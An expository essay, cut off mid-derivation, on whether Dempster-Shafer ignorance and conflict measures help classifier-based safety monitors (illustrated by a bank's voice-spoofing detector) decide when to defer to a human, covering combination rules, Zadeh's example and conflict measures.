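# Conflict and ignorance in Dempster-Shafer safety monitors: do they help decide when to defer to a human?

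## Monitors, human deferral and the claim to be tested

Dempster-Shafer theory is a mathematical theory of evidence. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its groundwork in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer gave it its standard form in a 1976 book. Ordinary probability divides one unit of belief among the possible answers to a question. Dempster-Shafer theory lets part of that unit stay uncommitted when the evidence does not narrow the answers down, and this part is called ignorance. The theory also measures how far two pieces of evidence point to incompatible answers, which is called conflict.

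Machine-learning researchers have built neural networks whose outputs they interpret in Dempster-Shafer terms, and one hoped-for use is safety monitoring. A learned safety monitor is a trained classifier that judges the inputs or outputs of another system and can raise an alarm or defer to a person. When it defers, it gives no verdict and the person decides. Papers that don't specify who receives the case usually call this "abstention". Deferring too rarely lets the monitor's errors through, while deferring too often leaves people with the work it was meant to save them. A good deferral rule therefore needs some signal of when the monitor is likely to be wrong. Ordinary classifiers already provide a confidence figure for this purpose, so the question is whether ignorance and conflict are better signals.

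### A monitor for voices

Suppose a bank identifies customers by voice over the telephone. A monitor labels each recording "genuine" (the customer is speaking) or "spoofed" (someone is playing a recording or a synthetic voice that imitates the customer). It can also hand the call to a member of staff. The same scheme fits a ship's positioning receiver, whose signal comes either from satellites ("genuine") or from a transmitter that imitates them ("spoofed").

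A similar monitor is in daily use in Britain. The official record of the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login*, published in December 2025, describes neural networks that take a short selfie video and output either "liveness detected" or "no liveness detected". The app handles about 100,000 identity checks a month. According to the *GOV.UK One Login* privacy notice, the check has to catch mannequins, wax figures, 3D masks, pictures and deepfakes. The process is fully automated by default, but for some services, such as driving licence checks, a human reviewer can step in after the automated check has returned a negative verdict. This differs from deferral, in which a person steps in because the monitor has not reached a verdict.

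### From logits to deferral

For each recording the bank's network computes two raw scores, one per label. These are the logits, $z_g$ for "genuine" and $z_s$ for "spoofed". They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_g = \frac{e^{z_g}}{e^{z_g}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_g-z_s)}}$$

Logits of 4 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The larger of the two, 0.95, is the softmax confidence.

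The simplest deferral rule compares that number with a threshold. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in text that mixes languages, includes this rule as a baseline. If the larger of the two class probabilities falls below the threshold, the post goes to human review. Otherwise, the system allows or flags it automatically. In the main run the threshold was 0.965, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.3 between the logits. The experimenters tuned it on clean English text and kept it fixed for every test condition. Any bank would also have to choose its threshold using the calls it already has, then apply it to kinds of calls it has never received.

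*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets two thresholds on a single score. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. With two classes and thresholds symmetric around 0.5, this is the same rule as before. With uneven thresholds, the bank can require more certainty to admit a caller than to turn one away. Muric and Minton also find regions in their simulations where extra review brings almost no benefit.

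Coverage is the share of inputs on which the monitor decides by itself. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies surface defects in industrial products, coverage was only 12 per cent, because a confidence threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of 270 test images to human review. The classifier made two errors in the whole test, both on reviewed images. All 33 automatic decisions were right, but so small a sample is compatible with a true accuracy of only 89 per cent. Both errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60, and the classifier was right on all 223 images between 0.60 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.60 would therefore have caught the same two errors at 95 per cent coverage, though nobody could have known that beforehand, and two errors are far too few to set a threshold by. When a human reviews nearly every input, catching every error is weak evidence that the deferral rule works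 well.

Large operators also route cases this way. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes automated systems that check content before it appears. These systems remove flagged content themselves only if there is "a high degree of confidence" that it breaks the rules. TikTok names nudity and youth safety as the clear-cut areas. Human safety teams review the remaining flagged content and either remove it or let it be posted. Content with no identified violation is posted without this review. Moderators therefore receive only uncertain alarms by this route, and a missed violation has to be found in another way, for instance through a user's report or because the video has drawn many views.

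### Two meanings of one half

The second form of the softmax formula depends only on the difference between the logits, so softmax discards any information that their overall level might contain. For example, logits of 0 and 0 give each label a probability of 0.5, and so do logits of 9 and 9.

Suppose the bank receives two calls, and the monitor outputs 0.5 for both. The first recording is two seconds of static with one syllable in it, so it contains almost no evidence for either label. The second is a clear minute of speech with a good deal of evidence for both labels, because it has the breathing and room echo of a live speaker but also the faint, regular artefacts of a speech synthesiser. A threshold on softmax confidence sends both calls to the same member of staff with the same score. That person would want to ask the first caller to ring back on a better line and pass the second recording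 to a fraud specialist.

*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) calls a lack of evidence vacuity, or ignorance. It calls disagreement among the alternatives discord, and lists dissonance and conflict as synonyms. The arithmetic proves only that softmax would lose any information about the amount of evidence held in the level of a trained network's logits. It does not show whether that level measures evidence.

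Machine learning more commonly divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness. After thousands of throws of a loaded die, we know how often each face comes up but still can't predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. Guo and colleagues class both ignorance (vacuity) and conflict (discord) as epistemic, so it is best not to equate conflict with aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance with epistemic uncertainty.

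A single confidence score can also mislead about which cases need human review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), which uses public data on how people rated online comments, warns that a content moderation model's confidence can be higher where raters disagree more. A threshold rule would then keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language away from reviewers, although human judgement matters most in these cases. This is evidence against using raw confidence to decide when to defer, but it is not yet evidence for Dempster-Shafer methods, because disagreement among people differs from conflict within a classifier's evidence.

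### Three kinds of troublesome input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data. For example, a genuine customer who has lost her larynx might speak through an electronic device held to her throat, producing a kind of voice that the training set didn't include. The monitor has no basis for a verdict, so it should defer to a human. An input is near-OOD if it resembles the training data, such as an unfamiliar accent, and far-OOD if it does not, such as a fire alarm on the line.

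A spoofed input is fabricated to pass as coming from a genuine source. For example, a fraudster might clone a customer's voice from a podcast and play the clone over the phone. Such an input may or may not be OOD. If the training data held many clones from the same synthesiser, the call is familiar, and the right output is a confident "spoofed". If the synthesiser is too new to appear in the training data, the call is both spoofed and OOD.

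An adversarially perturbed input is a real input that someone has changed slightly, by optimising against a model, to make the model err. Here the attacker might take a real recording of the customer and add a faint hiss, adjusting it step by step against the monitor until the label flips from "genuine" to "spoofed". The bank would then lock the customer out, although she would sound the same to a human.

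Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set, whether it is spoofed depends on where it came from, and whether it is adversarially perturbed depends on the particular model. An input can fit more than one definition, as when a fraudster adds a computed hiss to a cloned voice to flip the label. The monitor should hand an OOD input to a human but reject a familiar spoof by itself. For an adversarially perturbed input, it should ideally give the label it would have given without the perturbation, and deferring is the second-best outcome.

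### How researchers score a monitor

Coverage should be high on familiar inputs and low on those the monitor should hand over to a human. It depends on the chosen threshold, so researchers often report measures computed across all thresholds.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Which cases count as positive depends on the task, and in OOD detection they are usually the OOD inputs. Suppose three familiar calls have ignorance scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD calls have 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD call has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one OOD and one familiar call, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if ignorance mass merely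 restated softmax confidence on another scale, with all inputs in the same order of doubtfulness, the two would have identical AUROCs.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases that raise an alarm. Chance level for AUPR is the share of positives in the test set. An AUPR of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance when half the test calls are spoofed, but far better than chance when one in a hundred is. This makes AUPR figures hard to compare across test sets with different shares of positives.

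The usual measure for spoofing is the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system accepts spoofed inputs and rejects genuine ones at the same rate. Lower is better. A stricter threshold lets fewer spoofed inputs through but rejects more genuine ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes this trade-off for its own face liveness service, and leaves customers to make the final decision using a threshold, human judgement or both. Deployed systems rarely operate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. In the certified tests that the Government Digital Service cites for its liveness supplier, no spoofing attack succeeded in over 10,000 trials, while the system wrongly rejected 0.14 per cent of legitimate users.

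### The claim in five premises

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) make a recent version of the claim in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*. They use an evidential network, whose outputs they read as amounts of evidence for each class. They run it on several copies of an input, altered in ways that should not change the correct label, and lower the total evidence when the results disagree. They report that this cuts coverage by up to about 55 per cent on OOD inputs and about 90 per cent on adversarially perturbed ones, with little loss on familiar inputs.

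The general claim is that a deferral rule based on ignorance and conflict works better than one based on softmax confidence when inputs are out-of-distribution, spoofed or adversarially perturbed. The claim depends on five premises.

1. A network's output can be turned into masses that mean what the theory says. Masses are the shares into which the theory divides belief. An ignorance mass of 0.8 on a call should reflect a real shortage of evidence about that call, and not just the formula that someone chose for converting logits.
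2. A deferral rule can use the difference between ignorance and conflict. At the bank, the static and the suspicious minute of speech would have to lead to different actions, or at least to better choices about which calls reach a person.
3. Unfamiliar inputs raise ignorance mass, and do so better than they lower softmax confidence. The comparison is essential. If confidence also drops on the customer with the electronic voice, the bank gains nothing from a second number that rises at the same moment.
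4. Ignorance and conflict respond to different faults. A dead microphone should raise the one, and two working sensors that contradict each other should raise the other. If both figures rise and fall together, the monitor has one signal under two names.
5. All this holds when someone designs the input to deceive. The hardest case is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker aims at the whole defended system, including the part that decides when to defer.

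Some of these premises could be false without undermining the others. If ignorance mass tracked unfamiliarity well but conflict was noise, the bank could defer on ignorance alone. If the masses lacked their official meaning, they might still rank calls usefully, but the bank would have to fit its threshold to data, as it does with softmax confidence, because the theory would not help it choose one. The premise about deception is harder to give up, at least for a bank that installed its monitor because of people who fake voices.

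## How ignorance differs from conflict in belief functions

A bank needs different numbers for two seconds of static and a suspicious minute of speech if it wants to treat the two calls differently. Dempster-Shafer theory provides them by assigning belief to sets of answers as well as to single answers. Researchers disagree about which formula should then combine the evidence, and some formulas put ignorance and conflict into the same number.

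### Mass, belief and plausibility

The frame of discernment, Θ, is the complete list of mutually exclusive answers under consideration. For the bank it is {genuine, spoofed}. A mass function $m$ divides one unit of belief among the subsets of Θ:

$$\sum_{A\subseteq\Theta} m(A)=1,\qquad m(\emptyset)=0$$

The mass $m(A)$ is the share of belief that the evidence supports assigning to the set $A$ but not to any smaller set within it. The empty set has zero mass because one of the listed answers must be true.

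Denœux (2019), in *Belief functions and Machine Learning*, derives a mass function from a sensor that may be broken. A car has to classify what lies ahead as grass, road, tree, obstacle or sky. Its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates a tree or an obstacle but doesn't distinguish between them. The lidar is reliable with probability 0.9, so $m(\{\text{tree, obstacle}\})=0.9$. The remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all five classes, $m(\Theta)=0.1$, because an unreliable lidar's signal carries no information. This 0.1 does not count against a tree, since a broken lidar gives no evidence for grass.

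The construction goes back to Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. He began with ordinary probabilities on one set (here, the two states of the lidar) and linked each member of it to a set of possible answers. Each answer then has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Shafer's 1976 book put the lower values at the centre of the theory, as degrees of belief. In today's notation, belief and plausibility are

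$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B),\qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)=1-Bel(\bar A)$$

where $\bar A$ is the set of all answers outside $A$. Belief adds up the mass that implies $A$, and plausibility adds up the mass that is compatible with $A$. In the lidar example, "tree" has belief 0 and plausibility 1, because nothing supports it in particular and nothing speaks against it. "Road" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1. The set {tree, obstacle} has belief 0.9 and plausibility 1.

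The lidar's mass function is simple, meaning it gives mass $s$ to one set and the remaining $1-s$ to Θ. If $s$ is zero, this is the vacuous mass function, $m(\Theta)=1$, which represents complete ignorance.

Doubt about a source can also come in afterwards. Shafer's discounting multiplies the masses by a reliability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder to Θ:

$$m^{\alpha}(A)=\alpha\, m(A)\ \text{ for } A\neq\Theta,\qquad m^{\alpha}(\Theta)=1-\alpha\,(1-m(\Theta))$$

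Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to "genuine" and 0.1 to "spoofed", and the bank sets the detector's reliability at 0.7. The masses become 0.63 and 0.07, with 0.30 on Θ. That 0.30 reflects the bank's opinion of the detector, so it would be the same for a perfect telephone line and a terrible one unless the bank made $\alpha$ depend on the recording.

### An unknown coin and a fair one

*Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ignorance with a coin. If we know the coin is fair, heads and tails each get a mass of 0.5. If we know nothing about the coin, the set {heads, tails} gets a mass of 1, and heads and tails individually get 0. The belief and plausibility of heads are both 0.5 for the fair coin, but 0 and 1 respectively for the unknown coin.

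Someone who had to bet immediately would probably treat the two coins alike. The difference matters if they can learn more first, because a hundred throws would reveal a lot about the unknown coin and nothing useful about the fair one.

Evidence can also narrow the answers without settling on one. Suppose the bank used three labels, "genuine", "replayed" and "synthetic", and a detector found that the voice came from a loudspeaker. The mass would go to {replayed, synthetic}. The ignorance mass $m(\Theta)$ would be zero even though the monitor could not identify the type of fraud, and the bank could safely refuse the call. With only two labels, evidence cannot partly narrow the answers, because the only set with more than one answer is Θ itself.

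### Where Dempster's rule comes from

Now take the suspicious minute of speech. One detector picks up breathing and room echo, and gives 0.8 to "genuine" and 0.2 to Θ. Another picks up the artefacts of a synthesiser, and gives 0.8 to "spoofed" and 0.2 to Θ. We can treat both like the lidar, as sources that are reliable with probability 0.8. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

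| | Artefact detector reliable (0.8) | Artefact detector unreliable (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Breath detector reliable (0.8) | contradiction: 0.64 | genuine: 0.16 |
| Breath detector unreliable (0.2) | spoofed: 0.16 | genuine or spoofed: 0.04 |

The detectors can't both be reliable, because the call can't be both genuine and spoofed. The product mass that falls on such contradictions is the degree of conflict:

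$$\kappa=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Here κ is 0.64. Dempster's rule removes this mass and scales up the rest until it adds up to one again. If $q(A)$ is the total product mass of all pairs of sets whose overlap is exactly $A$, the combined mass of any non-empty set $A$ is

$$m(A)=\frac{q(A)}{1-\kappa}$$

Each label gets 0.16/0.36, or 0.444, and Θ gets 0.04/0.36, or 0.111. If κ is 1, no mass remains to scale up, so the rule has no result.

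The derivation first assumes that the sources are independent and then conditions on their not contradicting each other. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (1993, online 2013), Wilson questions this order, because if we know that two states of the sources exclude each other, we already know that the sources are not independent. Shafer's answer was a story in which several people independently pick codes at random and use them to encrypt true messages. The recipient knows the chance of each code but not which ones they picked, so she decodes every message with every code and finds that some combinations contradict each other. The codes in this story really are picked independently, before any contradiction is found. But Wilson points out that it is often very hard to say whether actual evidence resembles such messages, and prefers to derive the rule from explicit assumptions about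 how sources combine.

In their foreword to Yager and Liu (2007), *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, Dempster and Shafer list a question that people had been asking since the 1980s: "How do we tell if bodies of evidence are independent?" The question matters for a safety monitor because two detectors trained on the same recordings will probably make some of the same mistakes, and Dempster's rule will then count shared evidence twice.

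### One call under three rules

Other rules keep the multiplication table and do something else with the 0.64. Yager's rule of 1987 adds it to Θ. The reasoning is that if the sources contradict each other, we don't know which to trust, so we are back to not knowing the answer. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, who builds a network on this rule, writes the combined ignorance mass as

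$$m(\Theta)=m_1(\Theta)\,m_2(\Theta)+\kappa$$

Philippe Smets left the conflicting mass on the empty set by using Dempster's rule without the division by $1-\kappa$. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, describe this as the usual rule in his transferable belief model. Smets called the model "a theory in itself", and it is meant to describe a person's beliefs without deriving them from probabilities.

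The table shows each rule's result for the suspicious speech. The last column covers the two seconds of static, for which each detector assigns only 0.1 to its label and leaves 0.9 on Θ.

| Rule | Speech: genuine | Speech: spoofed | Speech: Θ | Speech: ∅ | Static: Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.818 |
| Yager | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Smets | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

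The choice of rule hardly matters for the static, but it determines what $m(\Theta)$ means for the speech. Suppose the bank defers every call with $m(\Theta)$ above 0.5. With Yager's rule it defers both calls, and the employee can't tell from $m(\Theta)$ which one is static. With Dempster's or Smets's rule it defers only the static, and needs another test to catch the speech. Mass on the whole frame therefore measures only ignorance under Smets's rule, but the sum of ignorance and conflict under Yager's. A monitor that uses Yager's rule can still report the two parts separately, as Sulc notes, if it stores them before adding them.

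The ignorance mass is harder to interpret under Dempster's rule, because dividing by $1-\kappa$ inflates the mass left after conflict is removed. Suppose both detectors give 0.99 to their incompatible labels. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.4975 to each label and 0.005 to Θ, while Yager's gives 0.98 to Θ. As both detectors become more certain, the mass on Θ approaches zero under Dempster's rule and one under Yager's.

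The masses from Dempster's rule are also close to those of the fair coin. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describes masses of 0.5 and 0.5 as maximally conflicting evidence and contrasts them with $m(\Theta)=1$, which produces the same probability of one half. Kempkes and colleagues use masses of 0.5 and 0.5 for a coin known to be fair. Both uses are legitimate, but someone who sees only the final masses can't tell strongly conflicting evidence from well-understood chance, so the monitor has to keep κ as well.

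Another drawback of Yager's rule is that the result depends on the order of combination. If a third detector also gives 0.8 to "genuine" and is combined after the first two, "genuine" gets a mass of 0.704. If the two detectors that favour "genuine" are combined first and the artefact detector last, "genuine" gets only 0.192 and Θ gets 0.776. Dempster's rule gives "genuine" 0.828 in either order. With more than two sources, users of Yager's rule must fix an order, average over orders or merge all the sources in one step.

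### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, illustrates it with two doctors diagnosing the same patient. One assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Their diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, with a product mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the conflict κ is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the tumour's mass by 1 − κ, which is also 0.0001. The tumour therefore gets a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

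Meningitis now has a plausibility of zero, and no later test could raise it, because Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of single answers before rescaling them. Yager's rule would leave 0.9999 on Θ, and Smets's would leave it on the empty set.

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han use 0.9 and 0.1 instead and get the same certainty. They also built the example as an electronic circuit, with one light-emitting diode per disease and one branch per doctor. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion diodes each received about 45 per cent of the current and the tumour diode about 10 per cent. Dezert and colleagues take this as evidence against Dempster's rule, but a circuit that adds currents will give the same result as a rule that averages opinions, whether or not averaging is the right way to combine diagnoses.

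Dezert and colleagues make a stronger argument. In an example with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, source 1 gives 0.6 to $a$ and 0.4 to $\{a,b\}$, while source 2 gives 0.9 to $c$, 0.05 to $\{a,b\}$ and 0.05 to Θ. The conflict κ is 0.9, yet Dempster's rule returns exactly the masses of source 1, so source 2 has no effect. They prove that this holds for any amount of conflict in an example of this form. Here the combined masses don't even look doubtful, so they would give no reason to defer if the monitor discarded κ.

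Defenders of the theory have several replies to Zadeh. The most useful in practice is that nobody should treat a doctor as infallible. Each doctor in the example gives one disease a probability of exactly zero, and the rule treats that disease as impossible. If we discount both doctors with a reliability of 0.99, each leaves 0.01 on Θ, and Dempster's rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and only 0.015 to the tumour. A one per cent doubt about each doctor therefore removes the absurd result. But such a small change also moves the tumour from certain to very unlikely, which shows how sensitive the rule is near total conflict.

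A related reply, which Rolf Haenni made in 2005 and the R Project guide develops, is that the model of the situation is at fault. The first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so they were working with different lists of diseases. If we assume only that at least one of them is right, a mass of 0.98 goes to the set {meningitis, concussion} and 0.0001 to the tumour alone. This seems a much more sensible summary, but a summary made this way can never be more precise than the doctors' separate opinions, even when they agree.

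Smets replies that the list of diseases may be incomplete. If the frame is open, mass on the empty set can mean that the patient has some fourth disease. Wilson considers open frames unnecessary, since one can add an element "something else" to an ordinary frame. In the example, if each doctor's diagnosis means "this disease or something else", the sets {meningitis, else} and {concussion, else} overlap in "something else". That element then receives 0.9999 under Dempster's rule, the same mass that Smets leaves on the empty set. Adding the element to the frame would not be enough by itself, because the doctors must also assign their masses to sets that include it.

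The assumption of independence is also open to doubt, since both doctors examined the same patient and may have read the same scan. The value of κ implies that, if the rule's assumptions were true, the doctors would avoid contradicting each other only one time in 10,000. It is more reasonable to give up an assumption than to believe that something so rare has just happened. The same applies to ordinary probability, because when all the mass lies on single answers, Dempster's rule multiplies two probability distributions and rescales the result, as Bayes's rule does for independent evidence when all answers are equally likely beforehand. Zadeh's example is therefore a weaker argument for softmax over belief functions than it first seems.

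Zadeh himself held that some evidence should not be combined at all. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a 1980s text despite its online date, describes a table with one row per individual and one column per source. Each cell contains the set of answers the source allows for that individual. Two sources are combinable only if someone could fill in the table so that the two cells in every row overlap. The doctors fail this test because "meningitis" overlaps with nothing in the other column. The bank's detectors also fail. In a table of 100 rows, 80 would have "genuine" in one column and 80 would have "spoofed" in the other, so at least 60 rows would contain a contradiction.

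Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies that the restriction depends on how one builds the table, and offers another construction in which Dempster's rule still applies. The restriction would severely limit a monitor because it would rule out combining evidence on exactly those calls where the detectors strongly disagree, although the bank could treat the inability to combine as a reason to defer.

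### What κ measures

If a high κ is to trigger an alarm, it should be low when sources agree. It often isn't. Suppose two classifiers with $K$ classes each put a mass of $1/K$ on every class. Their mass functions are identical. Of the $K^2$ pairs of classes, $K$ match, and each pair has a product mass of $1/K^2$. The matching pairs therefore hold only $1/K$, and

$$\kappa=1-\frac{1}{K}$$

When two classifiers each spread their mass evenly over the individual classes, their conflict κ is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. If they had expressed their uncertainty as ignorance, with $m(\Theta)=1$, κ would have been zero. With two classes, opposite preferences of 0.7 and 0.3 against 0.3 and 0.7 raise κ only from 0.5 to 0.58.

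The same thing happens as the number of sources grows. Suppose ten detectors all give 0.9 to "genuine" and 0.1 to "spoofed". Smets's rule then puts 0.65 on the empty set, even though all ten favour the same label. A bank that added more detectors would have to raise its alarm threshold to keep its alarm rate from rising.

Daniel, in *A Comparison of Conflicts between Belief Functions*, uses "autoconflict" for the empty-set mass produced by combining numerically identical belief functions. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination of belief functions* (2013) attributes the idea to Osswald and Martin, who describe it as the conflict intrinsic to a single belief function. A uniform mass function already divides its belief among incompatible answers, so κ mixes this internal division with any disagreement between the sources.

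Independence is again part of the explanation. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003) generalises Dempster's rule by replacing its table of products with any table whose rows and columns add up to the two sources' masses. Two uniform classifiers have a conflict of $1-1/K$ if they are independent, but zero if they are perfectly dependent and always point to the same class. Their mass functions are compatible with both tables. For the bank's two detectors, no table gives a conflict below 0.6, so they disagree whatever one assumes about dependence.

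In *Analyzing the degree of conflict among belief functions* (2006), Weiru Liu proposed that two mass functions conflict only if two numbers are both high. The first is κ. The second is the distance between the functions' betting probabilities, which we find by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. Smets called this step the pignistic transformation. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two functions give to any set of answers.

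This removes the false alarm for identical classifiers, whose bets have a distance of zero. The bank's detectors would bet on "genuine" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a distance of 0.8, and their κ is 0.64, so they do conflict. Distance alone would not be enough, because a source that is certain of "genuine" and one that is wholly ignorant have bets 0.5 apart, even though they don't contradict each other and their κ is zero. The bank would still have to choose the threshold for "high", which the theory does not supply.

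In *Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions* (2013), Destercke and Burger began with plain sets of answers, where consistency and conflict are easy to define. They worked out which properties a measure of conflict should have there, then extended those properties to belief functions. They treat independence as extra information that one may or may not have, instead of assuming it. *Several shades of conflict* summarises their conclusions that conflict is the inconsistency that appears when one combines the sources by intersecting their sets, and that distances are unsuitable measures of it. For example, the distance between {genuine} and {genuine, spoofed} is positive because the sets differ, but both can be true.

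These axioms do not rule out κ. *Several shades of conflict* defines a family of measures that satisfy them, and κ is the one that corresponds to the weakest definition of consistency. Daniel thought the early axiomatic studies had not yet captured the real nature of conflict. Ma, Zhan and Jiang (2021), in *A Measurement for Essential Conflict in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, later singled out conflict that no new evidence could correct. This distinction would be useful to a bank, which could ask a caller for another sentence when the conflict is correctable. There is still no single accepted measure, so researchers who report "conflict" in an experiment have to state which formula they used.

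### Inputs outside the frame

An out-of-distribution input can still have its answer inside the frame. The customer who speaks through an electronic device is genuine, even if the monitor has never heard such a voice. A fire alarm on the line falls outside the frame, because it is neither the customer nor an imitation of her. Whether the alarm gets a high ignorance mass depends on how the monitor builds its masses. *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning* (Tong, Xu and Denœux, 2021) notes that some methods assign such outliers to the whole frame and others to the empty set.

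If both detectors flag the sound as unfamiliar, they leave all their mass on Θ = {genuine, spoofed}, and the alarm appears as ignorance. This is good enough for deferral but not quite correct, because a mass of 1 on Θ still implies that the sound is either genuine or spoofed.

Denœux's lecture on machine learning illustrates the other treatment with an algorithm that sorts objects into two groups. An object halfway between the groups gets a mass of 1 on the set of both. An outlier gets 0.9 on the empty set and 0.1 on one of the groups. The algorithm assigns this empty-set mass directly, without any disagreement between sources, so mass on the empty set is not always conflict in the sense of κ. Normalising the outlier's masses as Dempster's rule does would raise the 0.1 to 1, and the outlier would count as a certain member of that group.

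The fire alarm can also cause conflict in the ordinary sense. Its echo in the room might lead the breath detector to give 0.8 to "genuine", while its steady electronic tone leads the artefact detector to give 0.8 to "spoofed". The suspicious minute of speech produced the same masses, so no combination rule could distinguish the two calls.

Finally, both detectors might misidentify the tone as a synthesiser and give 0.8 to "spoofed". Then κ is zero, and all three rules give 0.96 to "spoofed" and 0.04 to Θ. The monitor would report a fraud with no conflict and almost no ignorance. A different combination rule would not help, because the error is in the detectors' masses.

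## Reading masses from an ordinary softmax classifier

The fire alarm caused the bank's monitor to err because the detectors' masses were wrong, so the source of the masses matters a lot. The easiest source is a classifier that the bank already has. Denœux proved that one can read any classifier with a softmax output as combining many small pieces of evidence by Dempster's rule. This requires no retraining and leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

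### Weights of evidence

The last layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, called features, which the earlier layers compute from the input. With two classes, the network multiplies each feature $\phi_j$ by a coefficient $\beta_j$, adds up the products and adds a constant $\beta_0$, the bias. The sum is the difference between the two logits, and the softmax function turns it into a probability. Denœux divides the bias into one offset $\alpha_j$ per feature, so that each feature makes its own contribution:

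$$w_j=\beta_j\phi_j+\alpha_j,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=\beta_0$$

At the bank, a positive $w_j$ is evidence for "genuine" and a negative one is evidence for "spoofed". The size of $w_j$ is a weight of evidence, a measure of strength that Shafer defined in his 1976 book. A simple mass function with mass $s$ on its one set has the weight

$$w=-\ln(1-s)$$

A support of 0 has a weight of 0, a support of 0.8 has a weight of 1.61, and a support of 1, which is certainty, has an infinite weight. When two sources support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses on Θ, so their logarithmic weights add up.

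Let $w^+$ be the sum of all the weights for "genuine" and $w^-$ the sum of all the weights for "spoofed". The features now act like two opposed sources, one giving $1-e^{-w^+}$ to "genuine" and the other giving $1-e^{-w^-}$ to "spoofed". Dempster's rule combines them into

$$\kappa=(1-e^{-w^+})(1-e^{-w^-}),\qquad m(\Theta)=\frac{e^{-w^+-w^-}}{1-\kappa}=\frac{1}{e^{w^+}+e^{w^-}-1}$$

The plausibility of "genuine" is $e^{-w^-}/(1-\kappa)$, which is high when little evidence favours "spoofed". The plausibility of "spoofed" is $e^{-w^+}/(1-\kappa)$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

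$$\frac{Pl(\text{genuine})}{Pl(\text{genuine})+Pl(\text{spoofed})}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^+-w^-)}}$$

Since $w^+-w^-$ is the difference between the logits, this is exactly the softmax probability. With more than two classes, each feature gives evidence either for a class or for the set of all other classes, and the softmax probabilities are again the normalised plausibilities.

### Two inputs with a probability of one half

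The probability depends only on the difference between $w^+$ and $w^-$, but the masses depend on both. If no feature gives any evidence on a call, $w^+=w^-=0$, so κ is 0 and $m(\Theta)$ is 1. If instead $w^+=w^-=3$, the evidence on either side would by itself give its label a mass of 0.95. Combining the two sides gives a κ of 0.90, a mass of 0.487 on each label, and 0.026 on Θ.

Softmax gives 0.5 for both calls, but the masses separate them, as the bank wanted to separate static from a suspicious minute of speech. The additional information comes from the layer before the logits, where evidence of 3 for "genuine" and 3 for "spoofed" has not yet cancelled out.

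### How to divide the bias

Training determines the coefficients and the bias but not the offsets. Any offsets with the right sum produce the same probabilities and therefore the same training loss. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable. Changing the offsets can still change the masses completely.

Suppose, as a constructed example, that the monitor has a bias of zero and two features, one for breathing with a coefficient of 3 and one for synthesiser artefacts with a coefficient of −3. Genuine calls in the training data have a breath value of 2 and an artefact value of 0, and spoofed calls have 0 and 2, so each feature averages 1. The simplest choice is to set both offsets to zero, but offsets of −3 and 3 also add up to zero and are just as compatible with the trained network.

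Denœux chooses between such options by the least commitment principle: among the belief functions that satisfy the constraints, take the least informative. He measures information by the sum of the squared weights of evidence over the training set, and he picked squares because they make the calculation easy. The solution is

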